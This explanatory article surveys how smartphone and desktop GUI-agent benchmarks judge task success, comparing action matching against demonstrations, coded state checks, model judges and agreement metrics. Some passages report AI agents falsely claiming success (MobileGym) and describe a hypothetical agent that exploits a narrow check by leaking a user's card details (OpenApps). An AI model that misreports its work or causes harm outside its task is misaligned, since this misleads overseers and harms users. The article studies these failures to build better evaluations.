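# How benchmarks for smartphone and GUI agents detect task success automatically

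## What a success detector has to decide, and what it can see

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out instructions by operating a graphical user interface (GUI), for example by tapping, typing and scrolling on a phone or clicking in a browser or on a desktop. Most current agents run on large language models, many of which also take images as input. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025), a survey of phone agents, contrasts them with older scripts and macros, which repeat a fixed sequence of actions and tend to break when an app changes its layout. An agent has to work out the sequence itself from an instruction in ordinary language.

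Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are collections of tasks, each with an instruction and some way to tell whether the agent carried it out. A video game keeps score, but *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary apps and websites offer no such signal. A messaging app, for example, doesn't indicate when the right text has gone to the right person. A benchmark therefore needs a success detector, a procedure that decides whether a finished run succeeded or failed.

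*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the task "set an alarm for 6:00 PM" in several clock apps. The run succeeds if an enabled alarm exists for that time, whatever route the agent took and however the app stores its alarms. An alarm for 6:00 AM fails, and so does a disabled alarm for 6:00 PM. If the phone already had the right alarm before the run began, an agent that did nothing would pass, so Tran and colleagues fix the device's initial state along with the instruction, the success condition and a step limit.

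### Runs, recordings and two ways to evaluate

The record of one run is a trajectory. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, write it as a sequence

q, s₁, (r₁, a₁), s₂, (r₂, a₂), …, sₙ

where q is the task, each s is a state of the device (in practice, a screenshot), each r is the reasoning the agent wrote down at that step, and each a is the action it then took. The last state, sₙ, is where the agent left things. A detector, in their notation, is a function from this sequence to 0 (failure) or 1 (success). Some benchmarks also give part marks. AndroidWorld has a task to turn on WiFi and open a certain app, and an agent that manages only one of the two gets half the reward.

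A demonstration is a trajectory in which a person, rather than an agent, does the task correctly. For *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, annotators carried out each instruction on a physical device while the researchers recorded the screenshot, the structured description of the screen and the action at every step. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) was the largest collection of phone demonstrations at the time, with 715,142 episodes. Most came from raters who operated an emulated phone with a mouse and keyboard and pressed a button when they thought they had finished.

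Demonstrations make it possible to evaluate an agent offline, by scoring its predicted actions on recorded screens without running any app. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the procedure. At each step, the agent receives the history of the demonstration up to that point and predicts the next action, and a program compares the prediction with what the human did. The agent then receives the next recorded screen, regardless of its prediction. For example, if the human opened the clock app from the home screen but the agent would have searched for it by name, the agent still gets the screen that followed the human's action. Because the agent's actions are never carried out, "success" can only mean agreement with the recording.

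In online evaluation, the agent acts on a live device or an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and the detector judges what happened. AndroidWorld runs its 116 tasks on an emulated Pixel 6 and resets the clock to the same minute of 15 October 2023 before each one, so that anything that depends on the date stays the same. According to *MobiBench* (2025), offline benchmarks are easy to scale and repeat but penalise an agent for taking a different, equally valid path, while online benchmarks allow any path but take more engineering and are harder to reproduce.

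### Why people set the standard

A task counts as done roughly when the person who requested it would accept the result, so researchers usually test an automatic detector by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 931 trajectories for this purpose. Nine graduate students did the rating, with two to four assigned to each trajectory. They watched the run as a video, could step through the screenshots, and marked it as a success or failure.

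On average, any two raters gave the same verdict on 88.4% of trajectories, and they settled the rest by discussion. Some of the disagreement was presumably carelessness, but some of it may have other causes. Cui and colleagues note that for some tasks the deciding evidence never appears on the screen, and that people who see only the screenshots also find such runs hard to judge. Human labels are therefore somewhat noisy, and a detector that occasionally disagrees with them may be right.

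Benchmarks automate success detection mainly because human judging takes so much labour. *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 340 smartphone tasks, calls human detection "accurate but resource-intensive". Rawles and colleagues had earlier found for *Android in the Wild* that judging an agent live takes constant attention and makes mistakes likely, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) says many benchmarks now use language models as judges because of the cost of human evaluation. One pass of SPA-Bench required 3,700 verdicts, since it ran ten agents on all its tasks and one more on the 300 that stay within a single app. Tran and colleagues needed over 20,000 verdicts to test 13 agents on 520 combinations of task and app, three times each. Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning, where the agent practises and gets a reward when it succeeds, also need a verdict on every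 practice run.

### What there is to look at

The easiest evidence to collect is the list of actions. For the alarm, it might be taps on the clock icon, the plus sign, "6", "PM" and "Save". The list records what the agent attempted, not how the app responded. If the last tap missed "Save" by a few pixels, the alarm wouldn't be saved, but the list would look nearly the same.

Screenshots show what a person would have seen, but only at the moments of capture. In the instructions for their model-based evaluator, Chen and colleagues warn that quick pop-ups may fall between two screenshots and tell it to consult the actions when in doubt. For example, if a clock app shows a confirmation for a second and then returns to the home screen, the screenshots could miss the alarm entirely.

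The view hierarchy is Android's structured text description of the elements on a screen, such as a label that reads "6:00 PM" or a switch that is on. A detector can use it without having to recognise anything in an image. However, *Android in the Wild* reports that the view hierarchy leaves out content in a WebView (a web page inside an app) or a Canvas (an area that the app draws directly), and that only apps registered as accessibility tools can read it.

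A success detector can also check state that the screen doesn't show. Cui and colleagues call this the latent state, which includes files, configurations and background processes, and they call what the screen shows the surface state. AndroidWorld reads stored data through the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a developer tool that gives its checks access to files, app databases and system settings. To confirm that the agent sent a text message, a check looks for the message in the messaging database; to confirm a new drawing, it looks for the file; to confirm that WiFi is on, it reads the setting. Where stored state is impractical to inspect, the benchmark checks the screen instead. For example, one task asks the agent to set a timer without starting it, and the check reads the digits on display. Rawles and colleagues also picked apps that need no login and keep their data on the device, whereas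 many of the most popular apps require a login and keep their data elsewhere.

The last source of evidence is what the agent itself reports. Some tasks, such as the question in *Android in the Wild* about how much it costs to rent a two-bedroom apartment in San Francisco, change nothing on the phone. The outcome is then the agent's final answer, which a detector has to compare with a correct one. The agent's announcement that it has finished is weaker evidence. M3A, the best agent in SPA-Bench, declared itself done on about 85% of the English single-app tasks, and by the benchmark's count it was wrong in 24% of those cases.

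### What the detector looks at, and who judges

Chen and colleagues sort automatic detectors by the evidence they use:

- Action-based detection compares the agent's actions with a human demonstration. Its difficulty is that a task may have many correct sequences.
- State-based detection checks whether the apps or the device reached the essential states, the conditions that every correct run must pass through whatever its route. Here the difficulty is to say what the right state is, and a check on states may miss small actions.
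- Hybrid detection uses both, which leaves the problem of how to combine them well.

SPA-Bench classifies AndroidArena as checking only actions; AndroidWorld, LlamaTouch and B-MoCA as checking only states; and MobileAgentBench and itself as checking both. The "state" label covers different methods. AndroidWorld reads device state, whereas LlamaTouch, according to the comparison table in the *AndroidWorld* paper, matches screens.

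The categories of actions, states and hybrid don't fully describe AndroidArena's detector. The same comparison table lists its method as action matching or a language model, and Wang and colleagues describe it as direct judgment by GPT-4, which reads a text account of the run. These descriptions are consistent, because the categories cover only what a detector looks at. What judges success is a separate question, which has come to matter more since language models became good enough to do it.

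A success detector can be a coded check, which is a program written for one task or task template, or a model judge, which is a language or vision-language model that decides from the trajectory whether the task succeeded. Both kinds can use actions, states or a mixture as evidence. SPA-Bench's detector, for instance, uses a mixture and leaves the final verdict to a model.

A more recent answer is the evidence-seeking evaluator, a model that inspects files, settings or screens after the run before it decides. The one that Cui and colleagues built starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's operations. If those leave the result unclear, it retrieves earlier screenshots, and if it still can't tell, it operates the device itself. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests evaluators of this kind, first replays the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state of the run so that the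 evaluator can inspect it. This type slightly blurs the line between the two questions, because an evaluator that can look for evidence also has more evidence available to it.

For the 6:00 PM alarm, an action-based detector would compare the agent's taps with those in the recorded human demonstration. A state-based coded check would search the clock app's stored data for an alarm at 18:00 that is switched on. A hybrid detector might require "6:00 PM" on the final screen and a tap on "Save" before it. A model judge would decide whether the screenshots show the alarm set and enabled. An evidence-seeking evaluator could reopen the clock app and read the list of alarms.

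### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a failed run that it marks as a success, such as an alarm for 6:00 AM that slips through. A false negative is a successful run that it marks as a failure. True positives and true negatives are the verdicts it gets right. With TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts, the common measures are:

- accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right: (TP + TN) / all runs
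- precision, the share of its "success" verdicts that are right: TP / (TP + FP)
- recall, the share of truly successful runs that it recognises: TP / (TP + FN)
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Accuracy is the easiest metric to understand, but also the most likely to mislead. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and 6 of them succeed. The table compares two invented detectors, one of which always answers "fail".

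| | Always answers "fail" | Examines each run |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 5 |
| False positives | 0 | 5 |
| False negatives | 6 | 1 |
| True negatives | 94 | 89 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Precision | undefined (0/0) | 50% |
| Recall | 0% | 83% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Both score 94%, but only one can find a successful run. A success rate of 6% is realistic. The ten agents tested on SPA-Bench's tasks that span several apps averaged 5%. Chen and colleagues report F1 for their detector on these tasks, and note that when over 90% of cases are true negatives, a few errors change the score a lot.

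Cohen's kappa, in the last row, corrects for chance agreement. It is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement between two sets of verdicts and pₑ is the agreement expected if each side gave its verdicts at random but kept its own proportions of "success" and "fail". The detector that always answers "fail" agrees with the truth 94% of the time, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. For the other detector, pₑ is 0.852, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. On the Landis and Koch scale, which many papers quote, a kappa above 0.8 is "almost perfect"; *CUA-Universe* (2026) uses the phrase for a kappa of 0.94 between its model judge and human labels.

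F1 can also mislead, because it ignores true negatives. If the example is reversed, so that 94 of the 100 runs succeed and the lazy detector always answers "success", its accuracy is again 94%, its recall is perfect and its F1 is 0.97, but its kappa is still 0. This case matters more than it used to, because recent systems cited by Tran and colleagues complete over 90% of tasks on live Android benchmarks.

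Kappa can also measure agreement between two people. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, two annotators independently labeled the same runs. They agreed on 97.7% of one agent's runs, with a kappa of 0.88. On another agent's runs they agreed more often, 98.6% of the time, but kappa was slightly lower, at 0.86, because more of that agreement could be expected by chance. The kappa formula puts chance agreement at about 81% for the first agent and 90% for the second.

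How informative an accuracy figure is therefore depends on the mix of successful and failed runs in the test set. Wang and colleagues kept their mix nearly even, with 492 successes and 439 failures. On their set, a detector that always answered "fail" would be 47% accurate. They also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right.

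## The case for matching actions to a demonstration

Once someone has recorded a demonstration, a program can score any number of agents against it without a phone or an emulator. The program only compares a few values, such as the type of action and the position of a tap, so scoring takes almost no compute and the same predictions always get the same score. Rawles and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "cheaper and reproducible at the expense of accuracy" when they proposed it for *Android in the Wild*.

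Researchers can also save effort by scoring only a sample of steps, because each step is judged independently. AndroidControl is a dataset of 15,283 phone demonstrations released with *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024). In that paper's experiments, accuracy on 500 random steps was within about two percentage points of accuracy on the full test set.

Recordings cover far more apps than live benchmarks do. AndroidControl spans 833 apps, including Amazon, Spotify and many regional ones, while AndroidWorld, whose tasks each need an installed app in a known state, covers 20. Once a task has been recorded, testing an agent on it requires no login and spends no real money. *ElderBench* evaluates 119 of its 249 tasks offline because they use payment, communication, ride-hailing, shopping and travel apps, where live runs would involve private accounts and content that keeps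 changing.

Scoring each step also shows where an agent goes wrong, which a single result for the whole task would hide. In the 2024 AndroidControl experiments, a fine-tuned model correctly chose to open an app 93.3% of the time, but chose to stop at the right moment only 38.6% of the time. Its most common mistake when it should have stopped was to keep scrolling.

AndroidControl can also separate planning from execution. Its annotators typed a short description before each action, such as "set the hours to 6", and researchers can choose whether to show it to the agent. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* reports both settings for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. With the descriptions, the model chose the right type of action on 93% of steps and got the whole action right on 84%. Without them, the figures fell to 77% and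 63%, so most of this model's difficulty was in deciding what to do next.

Developers can use the same step verdicts as training rewards. In that paper, an agent received one point for the right type of action and another for the right details. It produced 16 candidate answers for each recorded step, and the program scored them all. The training data came from HyperTrack, a collection of demonstrations in Chinese apps. The demonstrations average 5.1 steps, so one pass through 8,192 tasks would take roughly 670,000 verdicts. Agents trained with these rewards did slightly better on familiar apps than agents trained to imitate the demonstrations, and much better on unseen ones. However, the researchers measured this improvement with the same matching rules that supplied the rewards.

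### How the program compares two actions

The program first checks the type of action. If the demonstrator tapped and the agent typed, the step is marked wrong. But different types of action can have the same effect. On Android, the system's back action does the same thing as a tap on an on-screen "Back" button, and AndroidControl's rules accept either. They also accept a tap on an element labelled with an app's name in place of the command that opens the app. Under the older rules for *Android in the Wild*, an agent that used an app's own back button failed the step if the demonstrator had used the phone's.

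If both actions are taps, the program compares their positions. Rawles and colleagues count two taps as matching if they are within 14% of the screen distance of each other. On a screen 2,400 pixels tall, that is 336 pixels vertically, enough in many clock apps for a tap on "AM" to match a tap on "PM". They also accept two taps inside the same on-screen element, after enlarging its box to 240% of its size. *Android in the Wild* contains screenshots but no view hierarchy, so these boxes come from software that detects text and icons in the image. Its detections are noisy, which probably explains the generous margins.

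AndroidControl includes a structured description of every screen, which gives the location of each element. An agent's tap counts as correct if it lands inside the element that the demonstrator tapped, because Android responds to a touch anywhere within an element's bounds. This rule distinguishes "AM" from "PM" but accepts a tap on any part of the correct button. The researchers who trained agents on HyperTrack rewarded taps by the same rule. They also tried a reward that varied smoothly with the tap's position, and it worked about as well as the all-or-nothing version.

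Typed text is harder to compare because different wordings can serve the same purpose. The HyperTrack reward requires the demonstrator's exact text. *ReachAgent* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) accepts any text whose F1 score against the demonstrator's is above 0.8. F1 here measures the overlap between two texts, not a detector's accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's text that appears in the demonstrator's and the share of the demonstrator's text that appears in the agent's.

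The looser rule can also reject a good answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *LlamaTouch* that searching the Google Play Store for "Excel" or "Microsoft Excel" brings up the same app. If the demonstrator typed the longer name, an agent that types "Excel" fails the exact rule. It also fails the looser rule, because its two shares, counted in words, are 1 and 1/2, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

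*Android in the Wild* compares only the axis of a scroll, so scrolling up matches scrolling down. AndroidControl's rules and the HyperTrack reward also require the direction to match.

Agents also differ in which actions they can produce. An agent with no command for opening an app, for instance, would fail every step where the demonstrator used one. GUIEvalKit, the evaluation toolkit released with HyperTrack, therefore counts only steps where the predicted action exists in both the agent's vocabulary and the benchmark's, and reports a result only if at least 95% of the steps qualify.

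### From step scores to a task score

Rawles and colleagues calculate two scores for a task. The partial score is the number of correct steps divided by the number of steps in the demonstration. The complete score is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise.

Scores for completing whole tasks fall quickly as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right with independent probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. To complete 95% of five-step tasks, it needs about 99% accuracy on each step, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* calls this the "weakest link effect". Its fine-tuned model completed 21.3% of five-step tasks but 7.6% of six-step tasks, although its accuracy on individual steps was between 64% and 71%.

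The formula fits newer results fairly well too. In *BacktrackAgent*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on tasks that averaged 4.8 steps, and it put its actions in the right place on 84.9% of steps. If the steps were independent, the task score would be about 46%, and the actual score was 43.3%. An agent can therefore have a low task score and still choose most of its actions as the demonstrator would have. The formula also doesn't account for an agent noticing and correcting a mistake, as people often do.

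### Allowing for extra taps

AndroidArena, a benchmark of 221 tasks, relaxes the comparison to allow detours. In *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the agent operate real apps, then compare its full list of actions with the demonstration. The program finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions that appears in both in the same order, even if other actions come in between. In their example, where each letter is an action, the demonstration is ABCDEFG and the agent's run is AXYBUVWEFFFGZ, so the longest common subsequence is ABEFG.

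They calculate three scores from it, where L is the length of the demonstration:

- The task completion ratio is k/L, where k is the position in the demonstration of the last matched action. G is the seventh of seven actions, so the ratio is 1.
- The task reward adds up γ^(L−i) for every matched action i, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later actions count for more. With γ = 0.5, the example scores 1.80 out of a possible 1.98.
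- The reversed redundancy ratio is L divided by the length of the agent's run, here 7/13 or 0.54. A lower value means more wasted actions.

None of these measures determines whether a run succeeded, and AndroidArena uses GPT-4 to calculate its success rate. Zhang and colleagues describe a pass/fail version of the rule, in which a run succeeds if it contains the entire demonstration as a subsequence. The example fails by that standard because C and D are missing, even though its completion ratio is 1.

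Suppose the demonstration for the 6:00 PM alarm is five taps: the clock icon, the plus sign, "6", "PM" and "Save". The table shows how four agents would score.

| What the agent does | Offline steps matched | Subsequence rule | Right alarm set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same five taps | 5 of 5 | Pass | Yes |
| Taps "PM" twice | 4 of 5 | Pass | Yes |
| Taps "PM" before "6" | 4 of 5 | Fail | Yes |
| Taps "AM" after "PM", then saves | 4 of 5 | Pass | No |

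In offline evaluation, the agent that taps "PM" twice is marked wrong on one step because the demonstrator tapped "Save" where the agent made its second tap. Under the subsequence rule, the extra tap doesn't count against it.

If the agent swaps two taps and chooses "PM" before "6", offline scoring marks the first of those steps wrong. The next recorded screen shows the hour set to 6 and "AM" still selected, so the agent taps "PM" and matches the demonstration again. In a live run, the same swap still sets the correct alarm, but the subsequence rule rejects it because only four of the five taps can match in order.

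The check makes the opposite error with the last agent. It passes the agent because all five demonstrated taps are there in the right order, even though the extra tap changed the alarm to 6:00 AM. Ignoring extra actions is safe only when they don't undo anything.

Subsequence matching also depends on a demonstration without unnecessary actions, because every agent has to repeat any that it contains. Xing and colleagues asked their annotators to use the shortest sequence they could, and had them replay it to check that it worked. One of the main attractions of matching actions to a demonstration is that the agent doesn't need a working device. Subsequence matching loses this advantage because it allows detours, which lead to screens that nobody recorded.

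### Allowing for other routes

Recording both orders would fix the problem of the swapped taps, but recording every valid order soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car rental search with three filters that the user can apply in any order. The filters alone allow six correct sequences.

*ElderBench* reduces the problem by merging several demonstrations of a task into a graph. Each node is a state of the app, and each arrow is an action a person took from that state. The program compares features such as text, components and the app they belong to when deciding whether two recorded screens are the same state. An agent succeeds if its actions follow arrows to the final node and it then declares the task finished. Taps can be up to 50 pixels off, and typed text needs only an approximate match.

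For the alarm, one demonstration would choose "6" and then "PM", and another would do the reverse. Both begin on the new-alarm screen and arrive at a screen with both selected, so the graph splits into two paths that rejoin. If two demonstrations pass through the same screen halfway, merging them also lets an agent start as one person did and finish as the other did. But the merging must be accurate, because if the program treated the screens with "AM" and "PM" selected as the same state, an agent could skip the "PM" tap and still reach the end.

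The graph still contains only actions that somebody recorded. The best agent on *ElderBench*'s offline tasks completed 31% of them, while the best agent on its live tasks completed 76%. The two sets use different tasks and apps, but the researchers suggest that having to match a recorded action at every step may explain part of the gap.

ReachAgent's evaluation instead gives agents credit for reaching the pages a task requires. Wu and colleagues divide each task into "reach" subtasks, which require the agent to arrive at a page by any path, and "operate" subtasks, which require a particular action on a page. To add a product to a shopping cart, for example, the agent has to reach the product page, tap "Add to cart", select the right option and tap "OK". It can find the product by searching or by browsing the catalogue, and it isn't penalized for looking at other options first.

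This works without a phone because the test tasks come from Mobile3M, a dataset made by automatically exploring 49 apps and linking their pages into a graph. When an agent leaves the demonstrated route, the evaluation can often continue from another recorded page. ReachAgent got every action's position right on 38.8% of tasks and every action's text right on 33.1%, but it completed all the subtasks on 46.4%. Wu and colleagues couldn't calculate the subtask figure for their other test set, a cleaned version of *Android in the Wild*, because it contains only the pages in the demonstrations.

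Wu and colleagues count a BacktrackAgent run as successful if it includes the last page of the demonstration, however the agent got there. By this measure, the agent succeeded on 54.1% of the Mobile3M tasks, compared with 33.5% when every action had to match in both position and text. Both figures describe the same behaviour, so the difference of about 20 points comes from the rule. The looser rule is close to state-based detection because it depends almost entirely on where the agent arrived rather than on what it did.

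### How researchers use action matching now

Researchers now often use action matching to measure how well a model picks its next action. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a report on a family of models for operating computers and phones, calls AndroidControl an "offline planning benchmark" and uses it to compare models of different sizes. The 7B model had the highest success rate with step descriptions, and the 32B model had the highest without them. *ScaleTrack* (2025) reports separate scores for action type, target location and overall success on AndroidControl, as well as step scores on GUI-Odyssey, a set of tasks that span several apps.

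GUIEvalKit brings these two datasets together with HyperTrack, AiTZ and CAGUI, and supports over 30 models. In its tests, several models that can reason in writing before they act got better step scores with the reasoning turned off. Comparing that many models with the reasoning on and off would be slow on live phones.

Some researchers use matching alongside live tests. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict what an action will do before the agent takes it. They report success rates on both AndroidControl, which uses matching, and AndroidWorld, which is live. Using 2,500 AndroidControl samples, they also found that the agents they compared generally did worse when an action changed most of the screen. AndroidControl's recordings made this easy to study because they include the screens before and after each action.

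Researchers are also still producing recordings. For *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) started with phone logs that a smartphone manufacturer had collected from 90 people, then used language models to generate more examples. The combined dataset has over 700,000 actions in 52 apps. The logs include the tap coordinates, typed text and swipe directions that a matching program needs.

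Scores from different papers aren't always comparable, even on the same recordings. *ScaleTrack* found that earlier work on AndroidControl arranged the model's inputs differently, and that the wording used to describe past actions affected the results. The GUIEvalKit evaluation excludes steps that open an app from AndroidControl and HyperTrack, which changes the set of steps being scored. Reproducing a score therefore requires using the same prompt and rules as well as the same data, and GUIEvalKit is partly an attempt to standardize these.

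Its developers also offer a "semi-online" version, which changes the history the agent sees at each step. The history keeps the agent's own action and reasoning whenever the action matches the demonstration, and uses the demonstration only after a mismatch. The agent then works from something closer to its own record of the task, but it still sees only recorded screens. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* presents this version as an approximation to live evaluation rather than a replacement for it.

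## The case for checking the reached state with code

A coded check of the device's final state accepts any route to the goal. An agent can search or scroll, or take a wrong turn and come back, and still pass if the device ends up in the right state. The check is also deterministic, so the same state always gets the same verdict.

An agent can't pass a coded check of the reached state just by announcing that it has finished. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents on 256 phone tasks with coded checks, and the agents wrongly declared success in 16% to 40% of runs. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 59% of the tasks and wrongly declared success on another 34%. A benchmark that relied on the agent's own report would have scored it at about 93%.

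### One task from start to finish

AndroidWorld's task of sending a text message goes through five stages:

1. The program uses a random seed to generate a phone number and a message, and inserts both into the instruction.
2. It resets the device's clock and empties the text message database.
3. The agent works from screenshots and a structured description of the screen. It has at most 12 steps, about twice as many as a person needed.
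4. The program uses adb to read the database file in which Android keeps text messages, `mmssms.db`. It returns success if the file contains a message with the right number and the right text.
5. It empties the database again so that nothing carries over to the next task.

The same check works for any number and message, whereas a recorded demonstration fits only the values the demonstrator typed. Varying the values can also expose weaknesses that a fixed task would miss. In AndroidWorld's expense-tracking task, the M3A agent could choose a category that was already visible, such as "Housing". It consistently failed when the seed set the category to "Food", which it could reach only by scrolling sideways.

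Some combinations of random values might be impossible or already satisfied at the start. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), AndroidWorld's setup code makes this less likely, but no automated procedure checks every combination for these problems.

Much of the checking code is reusable. A test for whether a file exists works for a file manager, a notes app and a media player. Many Android apps keep their data in SQLite, a common database format, so AndroidWorld can use similar code to look for added or deleted rows in all of them. For deletion tasks, the setup code adds extra entries that the agent should leave alone. These can expose an agent that deletes too much, if the check tests whether they are still there.

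Rawles and colleagues argue that stored state is a more durable basis for judging success than the screen's appearance. They ran the benchmark on a Pixel 5 with Android 12, where some layouts differ from those on the usual Pixel 6 with Android 13. M3A succeeded on 28.4% of tasks, within the 26.3% to 33.2% range they got on the Pixel 6 with different seeds.

### A check for the alarm

AndroidWorld's clock tasks cover only the timer and the stopwatch. The pseudocode below shows how the same design could handle the 6:00 PM alarm in an imaginary clock app that stores alarms in a database table.

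```
task SetAlarm(hour = 18, minute = 0):

    initialise(device):
        delete all rows from the alarms table
        add an enabled alarm for 07:00

    is_successful(device):
        for row in read_table(device, "alarms"):
            if row.hour == hour
               and row.minute == minute
               and row.enabled:
                return 1
        return 0

    clean_up(device):
        delete all rows from the alarms table
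```

This check classifies all four agents from the earlier comparison correctly. It marks only the agent that switched back to "AM" as failed, because the others all leave an enabled alarm at 18:00.

The check can still be wrong in cases its author didn't consider. For example, it ignores which days an alarm repeats. AndroidWorld starts every task on a Sunday afternoon, so an alarm that rings only on Mondays would pass even though the user would hear nothing that evening. The check would also pass an agent that deleted the 7:00 AM alarm along the way.

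### Desktop files and company records

Smaller phone benchmarks use simpler rules. Rawles and colleagues report that B-MoCA and Mobile-Env use regular expressions, which are patterns that text has to match. They count six simple tasks in B-MoCA as of October 2024, such as turning on airplane mode, and 13 task templates in Mobile-Env, all in a single app.

Desktop programs store their work in many more ways, so *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits each check in two. A getter extracts evidence from the final state of a virtual machine, and an evaluator function scores it. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter retrieves the browser's cookie data and the evaluator checks for any that belong to Amazon. For a spreadsheet task, the getter fetches the finished file and the evaluator tests whether the table is accurate. If the right answer changes over time, as a researcher's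 citation count does, the getter retrieves the current value from the web.

OSWorld's 369 tasks required 134 different evaluator functions. To reach some of the evidence, Xie and colleagues also had to open debugging ports in Chrome and the VLC media player, write extensions for the code editor VS Code, and use reverse engineering tools to decrypt account information in the email program Thunderbird.

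Before the getter runs, OSWorld may save an open file or restart a program to make the result readable. This could also let an agent pass when it forgot to save its work, so the benchmark's designers have to decide how much of this preparation to do before reading the final state.

OSWorld also makes an exception to the rule that an agent's own report doesn't count as evidence of success. Thirty of its tasks are impossible, usually because they involve a feature that doesn't exist, and the agent passes them by reporting that it can't do them. An agent that reported every task as impossible would score 8.1%.

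A coded check can use data on a company's servers if the company allows it. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on ServiceNow, a web platform that companies use for IT support, human resources and similar work. The tasks run on real cloud copies of the product, which ServiceNow provides free to developers. To create a record, such as a new user profile, an agent fills in a form with up to 26 fields. The check then queries the database for the entry and compares its values with those in the instruction. Checks on orders from the product catalogue work the same way.

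Some of WorkArena's 33 tasks leave no record. If the agent has to sort or filter a list, browser-side code checks the resulting list. For navigation tasks, the check is based on which page the agent reached. For questions about charts or help articles, the check compares the agent's answer with acceptable ones. For example, if the correct customer satisfaction level is "8.5/10", "85%" also passes.

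A task with several requirements needs several checks. *OpenComputer* (2026), a desktop benchmark, counts a task as successful only if the agent meets every required criterion. It also reports the average fraction of checks passed, which shows how close the agent came.

Researchers also test the checks. Drouin and colleagues wrote a scripted solution for each WorkArena task, which confirms that the task is possible and helps them find tasks that a ServiceNow update has broken. Two of OSWorld's authors attempted each task that they hadn't written, looking for problems such as false positives and false negatives. Six volunteers who worked through AndroidWorld's tasks found over 30 bugs. This testing removes errors but doesn't measure how many remain.

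### One condition, many apps

AndroidWorld ties each task to a particular app. AnyAppBench, which Tran and colleagues published in September 2026, tests the same task in different apps. It has 100 task templates in ten categories, such as calendars, maps and clocks, and uses 52 apps, 11 of them from AndroidWorld.

Each template states a success condition without referring to any app, and the researchers write a separate verifier for every app that can do the task. For the 6:00 PM alarm, each verifier checks wherever its app stores the alarm. The researchers drop a task-app combination if they can't check the same condition in that app, or if a person can't complete the task using the agent's six basic actions.

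Tran and colleagues classify the verifiers by the evidence they use. They list 56 of the 100 templates as relying on durable state, such as a database row or a file. Another 28 rely on what the app shows or is doing at the end, and 16 use a mixture or depend on the app. All ten text message templates use durable state, probably because Android keeps messages in a shared database. No clock template can rely on durable state in every app, because only two of the clock apps store alarms in a form that the verifier can read. For the others, the verifier has to read the screen.

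The result of a screen check can depend on where the agent stops. If the agent sets an alarm and then returns to the home screen, a check that reads only the final screen will miss the alarm unless the code reopens the clock app.

Tran and colleagues found that the 13 agents averaged 43.6% on the original AndroidWorld apps and 31.4% on the new ones. Action matching couldn't easily support this comparison, because every app would need its own demonstrations. However, the comparison assumes that the verifiers are equally strict. If those for the new apps rejected more valid solutions, the agents would seem to generalise worse than they do. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that app-specific verifiers may miss acceptable alternatives. They also keep every app at a fixed version, because updates may break the verifiers.

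### One expected change or the whole state

The alarm check tests only for one expected change. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents can exploit such checks. In its example, an agent buys the right flight but also sends the user's credit card details to a third party, and a check for the booking alone would count this as a success.

OpenApps instead compares the whole state of its apps with a target. It consists of six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, which the researchers built themselves. Text files describe everything in the apps, such as all the calendar events and messages. The reward is

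r = 1 if sₜ = s_target, and 0 otherwise,

where sₜ is the complete state after step t and s_target is the state that the task should produce. An agent that adds the right event but deletes another one gets nothing.

The table applies both methods to the alarm task, assuming that the phone starts with a 7:00 AM alarm and that the target state also includes a plain 6:00 PM alarm.

| What the agent leaves behind | Check for one change | Whole-state comparison | Would the user accept it? |
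|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarms | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Only the 6:00 PM alarm | Pass | Fail | No |
| Both alarms, and a message to a stranger | Pass | Fail | No |
| Both alarms, the new one labelled "Evening" | Pass | Fail | Probably |
| Both alarms, and a different sort order for the list | Pass | Fail | Probably |

Checking for only one change produces false positives when the agent also does harm elsewhere. Comparing the whole state with a target state produces false negatives when the agent makes a harmless change that the target doesn't include. Neither method detects a change that the agent made and then reversed.

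Exact comparison works best when a task has only one correct result. The OpenApps task "Add buy milk to my to-do list" comes close to this. "Tell Jane I'll be there" has many correct results because the agent can word the message in different ways. For that task, the researchers would have to specify the wording, accept several target states or leave the message text out of the comparison.

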